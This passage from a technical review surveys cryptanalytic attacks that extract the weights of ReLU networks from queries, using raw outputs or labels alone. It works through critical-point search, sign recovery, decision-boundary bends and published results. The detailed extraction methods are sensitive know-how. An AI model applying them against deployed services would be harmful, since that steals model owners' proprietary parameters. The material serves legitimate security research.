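A square that extends 1 unit from the double-critical point in each direction meets the new piece at about (7.57, 1.48). If the square extends 2 units, the boundaries of neurons 2 and 5 also enter it, so the attacker returns to the smaller square. Only three of the four expected crossings are visible there. At the fourth, where neuron 3's line leaves the square on the right, neurons 4 and 5 are both inactive and the output has no kink. The missing crossing does no harm here because the attacker already knows where neuron 3's line runs.

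The new piece continues to (10, 3), where the first layer outputs 14, 5 and 6. The known weights and bias contribute 2·14 − 4·5 − 2 = 6. Neuron 4's value must be zero, so the missing weight times 6 must equal −6, which makes the weight −1.

The attacker corrects the direction partway along each piece. If the next double-critical point is a distance α away, Carlini and colleagues do this after a distance of √α. Suppose α is 900 and the first direction is wrong by one part in 100,000. Without a correction, the attacker would end up 0.009 off the boundary. If the search after √α = 30 units finds the boundary to within 10⁻⁹, the error at the end is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The rule makes sense only for distances above 1, since otherwise √α is at least as long as α.

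With more than two inputs, the attacker also has to choose among many directions along each piece. Carlini and colleagues aim for a "fully diverse" set of critical points, meaning that each neuron in the previous layer is active at one or more points and inactive at another. They report that steering towards a neuron seen in only one state takes several orders of magnitude fewer queries than choosing directions at random.

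Foerster and colleagues use the missing entries to direct their search for critical points, and they discard critical points that only repeat known ones. They also had to fix infinite loops in the earlier search. Liu and colleagues left that earlier search largely unchanged, and they give its limits as one reason their attack misses some weights.

### Which weights remain missing

A missing weight does not always matter. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective if the two neurons it connects are both active at some input in the searched region. Otherwise the weight never influences the output there, and the copy can use any value for it. They sort the weights their attack failed to recover by how the two neurons behave together:

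| Kind of missing weight | Both neurons active | Earlier neuron active, later one inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-effective | never | possible |
| Query-intensive | at some inputs | at some inputs |
| Unreachable | at some inputs | never |

A query-intensive weight is one that a longer search should find. Among the inputs that activate the earlier neuron, some also activate the later neuron and others don't. On a path from one kind of input to the other that keeps the earlier neuron active, the later neuron must switch somewhere, and that critical point reveals the weight.

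The argument assumes that such a path exists. The region where a first-layer neuron is active is connected, but the region where a deeper neuron is active can consist of several separate pieces. The later neuron could be active throughout one piece and inactive throughout another. The table would then list the weight as query-intensive even though no critical point reveals it.

An unreachable weight connects an earlier neuron to a later one that is active whenever the earlier one is, so the later neuron switches only where the earlier one is inactive. For example, in a one-input network with first-layer outputs p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), suppose a later neuron has the value wp − q + 1, with w positive. The weight w affects the output for positive x, but the neuron switches only at x = −1, where p is zero. In a network with more inputs, the neuron would have many critical points, but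 the earlier neuron would be inactive at all of them, so none would reveal w.

An "unreachable" weight is therefore one that the attack cannot recover, though the outputs may still contain information about it. The kink at x = 0 belongs to the first layer, but its size depends on w. The attack does not use such kinks to recover later weights, and in a deep network the size of these kinks would also depend on layers the attacker does not yet know.

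Liu and colleagues counted the missing weights in three networks with eight hidden layers each. At every layer, they gave the attack the correct weights for the earlier layers.

| Network | Critical points per layer | Non-effective | Unreachable | Query-intensive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, width 8 | 3,000 | 98 | 5 | 18 | 91.75% |
| MNIST, width 8 | 3,000 | 104 | 8 | 11 | 74.12% |
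| MNIST, width 8 | 6,000 | 102 | 8 | 5 | 74.78% |
| MNIST, width 16 | 3,000 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 71.35% |
| MNIST, width 16 | 6,000 | 96 | 0 | 7 | 79.53% |

In both MNIST networks, doubling the number of critical points cut the number of query-intensive weights by more than half but left the number of unreachable weights unchanged. The MNIST network of width 8 has 448 weights between its hidden layers, and almost a quarter of them were unreachable, meaning they had no effect in the searched region. Counting these weights against the attack would make it look worse than it is.

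### Coverage and approximate equivalence

Coverage, the last column of the table, is the share of the searched region where no unrecovered weight connects two active neurons, so the copy does not need the missing weights there. Liu and colleagues estimate it by running many random inputs through the network.

The percentage of weights recovered can be much higher than the coverage. In their complete attack on the MNIST network of width 8, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68% of the effective weights, but the coverage was only 74.82%. The first layer has 784 · 8 = 6,272 of the network's 6,728 weights, so an attacker who recovered only this layer would have 93% of the weights but could not reproduce the function.

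Some weights also matter much more than others. One unreachable weight in layer 7 of this network is in use at 11% of inputs. In the CIFAR-10 network, a single missing weight in layer 4 is in use at 23% of inputs and caused most of that layer's loss of coverage. Liu and colleagues expect that more queries or a slightly smaller search region would raise coverage considerably.

Coverage accounts for missing information but not for rounding errors in the recovered weights. The (ε, δ) measure of functional equivalence, which allows an error above ε on a share δ of the inputs, accounts for both. If δ is smaller than the uncovered share, ε must cover some inputs that use a missing weight and can be very large. As δ grows, ε falls steeply, then levels off once δ is large enough to exclude the uncovered inputs.

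In the complete attacks on the width-8 networks, Liu and colleagues obtained a relative error of at most 0.036% on 74% of the region for CIFAR-10 and at most 0.003% on 75% for MNIST. The copy may still be accurate on the rest, because a missing weight may be small or later neurons may block its effect.

These figures also do not measure how well the copies classify images. The test inputs fill a box that extends 1,000 units from the origin along each axis, while scaled pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. Images therefore occupy a tiny part of the box, and coverage could be higher or lower there.

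### Recovering the signs

Before moving on to the next layer, the attacker must determine each neuron's sign, which is the side of its boundary on which it is active. Foerster and colleagues found that the attacker cannot recover the next layer's signatures if even one sign is wrong. They also reversed signs in layer 2 of a copy of a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 128 neurons. The copy agreed with the original about 95% of the time with one sign reversed, and between 55% and 68% of the time with five reversed.

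If a network narrows enough from layer to layer, the attacker can change one neuron's value while holding the others in its layer fixed. The output then changes only on the neuron's active side, which reveals the neuron's sign. For other networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in the layer, testing each on critical points of a neuron in the next layer. If the signs are correct, some set of weights w and bias b must satisfy w·h + b = 0 at all of these points, where h is the layer's output.

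In the example network, neuron 4 has the critical points (0, 0), (4, 0), (10, 3) and (−10/3, 4). With the correct signs, the weights (1, −2, −0.5) and the bias −1 satisfy all four equations. If the attacker reverses the sign of neuron 2, the calculated outputs of neuron 2 at these points become 2, 0, 0 and 28/3. The first three equations then require the weights (1, 2, −1.5) and the bias −5, up to scale. These values give 40/3 instead of zero at the fourth point, so the attacker rejects this combination of signs.

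The test needs a diverse set of points. Neuron 1 is active at all four points, so reversing its sign would make its calculated output zero at each of them. A weight on neuron 1 alone would then satisfy every equation, so the attacker could not reject the wrong sign. Points on the boundary of neuron 5 avoid this problem because that boundary extends to both sides of neuron 1's boundary.

Exhaustive search needs few queries, but the number of combinations it must try doubles with each added neuron. For a layer of 25 neurons, Foerster and colleagues estimated that it would take about 36 hours, compared with five seconds for the method that Canales-Martínez and colleagues introduced.

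Canales-Martínez and colleagues call their main method the neuron wiggle. At a critical point of the neuron, the attacker chooses a small step that changes the neuron's value as much as possible, then takes it in both directions. Let s be the change in the output due to this neuron and n the change due to all the other active neurons in the layer. The output changes by s + n on the active side and by −n on the inactive side. The attacker assumes that the side with the larger change is the active one. This assumption is correct if s and n have the same sign, or if |s| is more than twice |n|.

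The method fails on neuron 3 of the example network. From (2, 2), a step of (0.05, 0.2) towards the neuron's active side changes the output by only 0.075, while the opposite step changes it by −0.5. Since s is −0.425 and n is 0.5, the two nearly cancel on the active side, and the attacker picks the wrong side.

To reduce such mistakes, Canales-Martínez and colleagues took a vote over 200 critical points and measured confidence as the share of points that agreed with the majority. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the vote was wrong for 10 of the 2,048 neurons, always with low confidence. They expected that using more critical points would correct these errors.

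Foerster and colleagues found instead that the confidence stops changing after about 10 to 15 points and that some neurons remain difficult. In the extreme case of neuron 3, the wiggle gives the wrong sign at every critical point where the neuron's kink is visible, so more votes would only make the attacker more certain of the wrong answer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had warned that the method might not suit layers with few neurons, where a step aimed at one neuron also moves the others noticeably.

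They used the wiggle only for layers 3 to 7 of their main attack. For the first two layers, they used the linear system that gives all the signs at once, with 257 queries per layer. For the last hidden layer, where each neuron has a fixed weight into the output, they measured these weights from the kinks and then solved another linear system for the signs.

Foerster and colleagues proposed handling the difficult neurons by trying every combination of their signs while recovering the next layer, and stopping the runs that produce errors. Ten difficult neurons would require up to 1,024 parallel runs.

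Liu and colleagues avoid this search by combining the linear system with the wiggle. At (2, 1) in the example network, the output has a slope of 2 along both axes. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the effects of the three first-layer neurons on the output, then

c₁ + c₂ + 0.5c₃ = 2,
c₁ − c₂ + 2c₃ = 2.

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. But if a wiggle at (3, 1) has shown that neuron 2 is inactive at (2, 1), then c₂ is zero, and the solution is c₁ = 2 and c₃ = 0. Neuron 3 must therefore be inactive at (2, 1), which corrects the wrong result from the wiggle.

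In general, the attacker needs an input where the number of inactive neurons plus the rank of the system is at least the layer's width. In the CIFAR-10 network of width 256, the rank averages about 68 from layer 4 on, so at a typical point the attacker would need about 188 inactive neurons, unless equations from neighboring regions raise the rank.

Liu and colleagues got 15 signs wrong in this wide network using the wiggle alone, and none using the combination. In layers 2 to 8 of the MNIST network of width 8, the wiggle alone recovered every sign only in layers 6 and 7, while the combination did so in all seven layers. These tests assumed exact weights for the earlier layers. Some votes in the wide network were close, with a confidence as low as 0.56, so the perfect result there does not guarantee success on other networks.

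### Layer-by-layer tests and complete attacks

Some published results come from end-to-end attacks, in which the attacker recovers every layer from queries and relies on its own imperfect estimates of the earlier weights. Others come from layer-by-layer tests, in which the experimenters supply the correct earlier weights for each layer. A layer-by-layer test shows whether a method can recover a given layer, but not whether an attacker would reach that layer.

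| Work | Hidden layers | Type of test | Result | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 3, of 20, 10 and 10 | end to end | complete, error below 10⁻⁷ | 228,000 | not reported |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 | signs only, signatures given | few signs wrong, all with low confidence | not reported in total | about 30 minutes on 256 cores (estimate) |
| Foerster and colleagues | 8 of 16 | layer by layer | 6 of 16 neurons in layer 4, none in layer 8 | not reported | stopped after 36 hours per layer |
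| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 16 | layer by layer | 99.82% of effective weights | 374 million | 11 h 17 min |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8, MNIST | end to end | 74.82% coverage | 296 million | 1 h 47 min |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8, CIFAR-10 | end to end | 73.47% coverage | 933 million | 19 h 31 min |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 16 | end to end | stopped at layer 7 | 237 million for signatures | 7 h 44 min for signatures |

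The most direct comparison tests the methods of Foerster and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST. In layer-by-layer tests, Foerster's method got stuck at layer 4, while Liu's recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every deeper layer.

Results on the same network also show how much the supplied weights help. In the layer-by-layer test, Liu and colleagues recovered 93.78% of the effective weights in layer 8. In the end-to-end attack, the share recovered fell from 99.61% in layer 4 to 91.63% in layer 5, 89.57% in layer 6 and 76.39% in layer 7. The attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, and with low precision, so it could not determine the signs and never reached layer 8.

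In the MNIST network of width 8, coverage was about the same layer by layer (74.12%) as end to end (74.82%), so accumulated errors reduced it little. In the CIFAR-10 network, coverage fell from 91.75% layer by layer to 73.47% end to end, largely because of the one missing weight in layer 4.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues based their 30-minute estimate on the assumption that each core handles one neuron of a layer. The wiggle averaged 234 seconds per neuron, so a single core would need about 17 hours for one layer. In the end-to-end attacks by Liu and colleagues, sign recovery took about four minutes for MNIST and 13 minutes for CIFAR-10, a small part of the total time. This supports Foerster and colleagues' conclusion that signature recovery is now the bottleneck.

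Networks of the same shape can also differ in how hard they are to recover. Carlini and colleagues trained their deeper networks on random data. Foerster and colleagues needed an average of 135 seconds to recover the signatures of a 64-neuron second layer in a network trained this way, but 496 seconds in one trained on MNIST. They attribute the longer time to trained neurons that rarely activate.

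The results also depend on the attacker's random choices. On the second layer of an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, one run by Foerster and colleagues recovered every neuron correctly in 54 seconds. Three other runs on the same layer each took more than 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong.

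## The same problem when only the predicted label is visible

Many services return only a predicted class, such as "dog" or "car". In this label-only setting, an attacker who steps across a critical point usually gets the same label on both sides, so they can't measure the kink. They can only see where the label changes, which is the decision boundary between two classes. The shape of this boundary depends on the weights.

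### Bends in the decision boundary

Suppose the example network returns one label where its output is positive and another where it is not. The decision boundary is then the set of inputs with an output of zero. It is straight within each linear region and bends where it crosses a neuron's critical boundary. Following it from the upper left of the plane to the lower left gives six bends:

| Bend (rounded) | Neuron that switches | Normal before the bend | Normal after the bend |
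|---|---|---|---|
| (−5.47, 4.47) | 1 | (−2.5, −10) | (0.5, −7) |
| (−3.33, 4.62) | 4 | (0.5, −7) | (2, −7) |
| (10.6, 8.6) | 2 | (2, −7) | (−6, 1) |
| (9.63, 2.77) | 4 | (−6, 1) | (−3.5, −3) |
| (12.55, −0.64) | 3 | (−3.5, −3) | (−1, 7) |
| (1.25, −2.25) | 1 | (−1, 7) | (−4, 4) |

Neuron 5 causes none of these bends. Without its contribution the output would be at least 3, so the output can be zero only where neuron 5 is active. Neuron 5 therefore affects every piece of the decision boundary but never switches on or off along it.

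Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first label-only attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The attack recovers the affine functions for different activation patterns. They showed that n + 1 suitable patterns are enough to recover all the parameters of a network with n neurons. The network must have a single output. By their analysis, the number of queries grows with 2ⁿ and the computation with n · 2^(n² + n + k), where k is the number of hidden layers. For the five neurons of the example network, the computation formula gives about 21 billion.

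*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2025, replaced this with a method based on bends in the decision boundary. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels, then uses a second boundary point nearby to get a direction along the flat piece. The attacker moves in that direction until the boundary departs from the straight line, which locates a bend.

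The attacker then measures the boundary's normal on each side of the bend. They take a small step off the boundary along one input axis, then search along another axis until they reach the boundary again. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of two entries of the normal. Repeating this for every axis gives the whole normal up to a constant factor.

### From intersection spaces to signatures

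In a network with d inputs, the decision boundary and a neuron's critical boundary each have d − 1 dimensions. Where they cross, they share a flat piece with d − 2 dimensions, which the Eurocrypt paper calls a dual space. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, renamed it an intersection space, because "dual space" already has another meaning in mathematics.

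An intersection space is also where the two neighboring pieces of the decision boundary meet, so the attacker can calculate it without seeing the critical boundary. The space contains every direction perpendicular to both pieces' normals.

In the example, d is 2, so each intersection space is a single point. Neuron 1 has two such points, and the line through them is x + y = −1, so the neuron's signature is (1, 1) and its bias is 1. With three inputs, each intersection space is a line, and the neuron's plane can still rotate around it. A second line with a different direction fixes the plane.

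A deeper neuron's critical boundary bends in the input space, but it is flat in terms of the previous layer's outputs h, where it is the hyperplane w·h + b = 0. The attacker knows the earlier layers, so they can calculate h at the bend and use Γ to convert the directions of the intersection space. For example, suppose the network had three inputs that could move the three first-layer outputs independently. Two intersection spaces of neuron 4 could then be these lines:

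- through (4, 1, 2) in the direction (2, 1, 0)
- through (3, 0.5, 2) in the direction (1, 0, 2)

Only multiples of (2, −4, −1) are perpendicular to both directions, and (2, −4, −1) is the weight vector of neuron 4. At (4, 1, 2), the weighted sum is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2, so the bias is −2. When previous-layer neurons are inactive, the attacker usually needs more than two spaces to recover every weight.

### Testing whether two spaces share a neuron

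To test whether two spaces lie in the same hyperplane, Ito and colleagues combine the converted directions of both spaces with the vector from a point on one to a point on the other. If the spaces do lie in the same hyperplane, the rank of these vectors is smaller than the number of previous-layer neurons active at either point.

For the two lines above, the vectors are (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0.5, 0). Their rank is 2, below 3, so the lines match. Neuron 5 could have an intersection space through (2, 1, 1) in the direction (5, 0, 3). Comparing this with the first line gives the vectors (2, 1, 0), (5, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 1), which have rank 3, so the attacker rejects the pair. Without the vector between the points, the rank could never exceed 2 and every pair of lines would pass the test.

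The Eurocrypt paper reports that rounding errors cause a false match in roughly one in a million comparisons. To remove these matches, it keeps only groups whose members all match each other and rechecks them in threes.

Comparing every pair is slow. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a faster test in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They express the two normals at a bend in terms of the target layer's inputs. With the right scaling, these normals differ by a multiple of the neuron's weights, so the weight vector lies in the plane they span. If two bends belong to the same neuron, their planes share this vector, so the four normals have rank at most 3. Testing 2,000 points this way took about four and a half minutes, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier test.

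They evaluated the test on a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, using internal gradients to find the bends. More than 99.9% of the matches were correct in every layer. The test matched 100% of the true pairs in the first two layers but 88.55% in the fourth, where rank deficiency affected 14% of the points. With labels alone, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and 26 signatures in the third layer.

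### False groups that share a hyperplane

Two intersection spaces can lie in one hyperplane without belonging to the same target-layer neuron. As in the raw-output setting, two pieces from one next-layer neuron pass the same-hyperplane test if the target layer has the same activation pattern at both, which happens often when a few patterns dominate.

Ito and colleagues found that the patterns can even differ in one target-layer neuron, as long as the two classes and all the other relevant states are the same. An intersection space satisfies the equations of both the critical boundary and the decision boundary. The neuron that changes state contributes to both equations, so a suitable combination of them cancels it out.

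Neuron 4's two bends show how this works in an attack on the first layer. Neurons 1 and 3 are active at both bends, but neuron 2 is active only at the second. At both bends, the first-layer outputs satisfy

The critical boundary of neuron 4 is 2h₁ − 4h₂ − h₃ − 2 = 0, and the decision boundary is 3h₁ − 4h₂ − 5h₃ + 6 = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes h₂ and leaves h₁ − 4h₃ + 8 = 0. In terms of the inputs, this is the line x + 7y = 29, which passes through both bends but does not belong to any neuron. Any two points lie on some line, but with more inputs the same calculation puts entire intersection spaces into one false hyperplane.

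To detect such a candidate, Ito and colleagues look for another place where its supposed boundary crosses the decision boundary. If the candidate is real, the decision boundary should bend there. They start from intersection points not used to calculate the candidate and try the shortest distances first, which makes them less likely to cross another neuron's boundary on the way.

In the example, the line x + 7y = 29 crosses the decision boundary again at about (−9.73, 5.53). The boundary doesn't bend there, so the attacker rejects the candidate. A real neuron could also fail this check if later neurons block its effect at the new crossing.

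### Mistaking a decision boundary for a neuron

Another error occurs only in the label-only setting. The bends at (−3.33, 4.62) and (10.6, 8.6) belong to neurons 4 and 2, but both lie on the same straight piece of the decision boundary, 2x − 7y + 39 = 0. An attacker who grouped them would recover the signature (2, −7), which is the normal of the decision boundary.

In deeper layers, two pieces of the decision boundary can have different normals in the input space but lie in the same hyperplane in the target layer's input space. Ito and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited variety of activation patterns in later layers, which leaves larger stretches of the decision boundary without bends.

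Searching for another bend does not help in this example, because the line 2x − 7y + 39 = 0 never meets the rest of the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues instead convert the candidate signature w into the input-space vector Γᵀw and compare it with the two measured normals at each bend. They reject the group if, at more than 99% of its points, the absolute cosine of the angle between this vector and the closer normal is at least 0.97. The absolute cosine is exactly 1 at both bends for the false signature (2, −7) and at most 0.86 for the correct signature of neuron 1.

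Chen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that their four-vector test has the same weakness, because a shared normal also lowers the rank. As an alternative, they propose taking one normal and subtracting its projection onto the other. In wide layers, the remaining vector is nearly parallel to the neuron's weights, so two points match if their remaining vectors are nearly parallel. This approximation was much less accurate in the middle layers of the 64-neuron MNIST network, so they used the four-vector test there.

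### Recovering missing weights from the next layer

A correct group can still lack a weight if the previous-layer neuron is inactive at all its intersection points. Ito and colleagues move from a known point along both boundaries at once, towards the region where that neuron becomes active. They then search there for a new intersection point, trying up to 16 starting points.

This approach cannot recover unreachable weights, which cannot be determined from any of the neuron's critical points. For these, they use cross-layer extraction, which they introduced in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* for persistent neurons. A persistent neuron is active at every input, so it has no critical points, but its output still affects later layers.

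In that earlier paper, Ito and colleagues argued that even an almost persistent neuron can stop the attack. They found that the number of queries needed to see some neurons switch grows exponentially with depth, so the Eurocrypt attack does not always run in polynomial time. In the example, neuron 5 behaves like a persistent neuron because it is active along the whole decision boundary.

Cross-layer extraction works because the ReLU leaves an active neuron's value unchanged. The neuron's weights therefore appear in the equation of a critical boundary in the next layer. Suppose the attacker knew that neuron 2 has a weight of 1 on x but did not know its weight on y. Where neuron 2 is active, the boundary of neuron 4 satisfies

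2h₁ − h₃ − 4x + 4y + 6 = 0.

The coefficient of y is −1 times that of x, so the missing weight is −1. To find these coefficients, the attacker needs intersection points with activation patterns that vary enough. In this small network, neuron 1 is active along the whole boundary of neuron 4, so the attacker could not separate h₁ from x and y.

### Signs from walks and from angles

The attack in the Eurocrypt paper finds a neuron's sign by walking along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend, until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the active side, the neuron's changing value affects the later layers, so the next bend usually comes sooner. The later neurons' values changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side as on the inactive side, so the attacker needs a vote over many points.

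The Eurocrypt paper reports correct signs for all 832 hidden neurons of a trained CIFAR-10 network, using at least 100 successful walks per neuron in the first and last hidden layers and 1,000 in the middle two. Thirteen neurons needed a second run. However, these experiments relied on internal access to the network and assumed that the earlier layers were known exactly. Signature recovery took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, excluding grouping, and sign recovery took about 8.5 hours.

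The Eurocrypt attack also left out the output layer, which has no ReLUs and so causes no bends. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) added a way to recover it and faster methods for layers narrower than the one before. Combining these methods with the Eurocrypt attack keeps the total running time polynomial.

Labels contain information about the output layer because the decision boundary is a linear equation in the last hidden layer's outputs. In the example, neurons 4 and 5 output 0 and 3 at the second bend, and 8 and 11 at (2, 43/7), another point on the decision boundary. If c₄ and c₅ are the output weights and b is the output bias, then

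3c₅ + b = 0,
8c₄ + 11c₅ + b = 0.

Up to a common factor, the solution is c₄ = 1, c₅ = −1 and b = 3. The labels on either side of the decision boundary determine the sign of the factor but not its size, since multiplying the output by a positive number doesn't change any label.

For the hidden layers, Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with the cosine method, which needs no new queries. At each bend, they calculated the cosine of the angle between Γᵀw and each of the two normals. The normal on the inactive side is a combination of vectors from the other active neurons. The normal on the active side also contains a multiple of Γᵀw, so its cosine should usually be further from zero.

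| Bend of neuron 1 | Cosine on the active side | Cosine on the inactive side | Difference of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−5.47, 4.47) | −0.65 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
| (1.25, −2.25) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The first bend points to the wrong side and the second to the correct one. Their average is only slightly positive, so the attacker needs more bends to be confident.

This simple version works poorly in deeper layers because Γ stretches some directions more than others. Training can also make the weights of different neurons point in similar directions. Ito and colleagues correct for the stretching and downweight directions that many other neurons share. Under simplified assumptions, they calculate that about 45 intersection spaces are enough for a result three standard errors from zero.

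They compared this corrected cosine method with the walks on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 intersection spaces per neuron. The cosine method got 506 of 510 signs right, while the walks got 337. The test went layer by layer, using exact measurements and the exact weights of earlier layers.

Once the attacker knows that enough other neurons are inactive, a single bend can determine a sign. If the attacker knows that neuron 2 is inactive at (−5.47, 4.47), the normal on neuron 1's inactive side must be a multiple of neuron 3's row, (0.5, 2). The normal (−2.5, −10) is −5 times this row, while (0.5, −7) is not a multiple of it. This method corrected the remaining four errors in the MNIST network.

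### Complete attacks on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues combined these steps into a complete attack that used only labels. They tested it on networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Errors from earlier layers make the signs less reliable in a complete attack. Ito and colleagues therefore assign the most certain signs first, then check whether each measured normal is a combination of the vectors from the neurons that should be active there. They then reverse one sign at a time, each time choosing the reversal that removes the most contradictions, until no single reversal reduces their number.

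| Network | Intersection spaces | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

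The four missing neurons were either never active or active on at most 1% of the test inputs. With each neuron's weights scaled to length one, every recovered weight vector was within 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ of the true one.

Collecting intersection spaces took almost all the queries, about 265,000 for each space. Most of these queries come from replacing simple output measurements with repeated searches for the decision boundary.

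### What agreement on Gaussian inputs measures

The agreement figures come from 100,000 random inputs, with each pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These inputs look like static because neighboring pixels are unrelated, and about half of their values are negative, unlike in scaled images.

The results show that the copy and the original nearly always assign the same class to this kind of noise, but not how often they agree on pictures of digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost never active on noise could be active on some images, and the copy would then lack its contribution. High agreement is also easier to achieve if a network assigns most noise to a few classes.

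The accurate weights are better evidence that the copies would work on real images, because their accuracy does not depend on the choice of test inputs. Still, the MNIST copy with four hidden layers disagreed with the original on 1,523 inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and missing neurons that are almost inactive as possible causes, but this copy had all 64 hidden neurons. Comparing the two networks on the MNIST test images would directly measure how often they agree on digits.

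### Does the artificial network count?

Ito and colleagues describe their attack as the first complete label-only extraction of trained, deep, fully connected ReLU networks. The restriction to fully connected networks matters because in May, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) had already published a paper on complete label-only attacks against convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image.

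The restriction to trained networks is more contentious. An updated version of the Eurocrypt paper also contains a complete label-only attack on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. According to Ito and colleagues, the network's weight matrices are orthogonal, and its biases make each neuron active at about half of the sampled inputs.

Ito and colleagues object that this construction makes sign recovery unusually easy. Where all the neurons in the earlier layers are active, Γ preserves lengths and angles. A walk on the target neuron's inactive side then leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron causes a bend first, the attacker must be on the active side, so no vote is necessary. They expect points where all the earlier neurons are active to be hard to find in ordinary networks.

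The artificial network shows that every step, including grouping and sign recovery, can work with labels alone. It is weak evidence about trained networks, since its design removes much of the difficulty of finding the signs. The updated paper's experiments on a trained CIFAR-10 network still use access to the network's internals. Ito and colleagues extracted trained networks, but the hidden layers were only 16 neurons wide, compared with up to 256 in the CIFAR-10 network.
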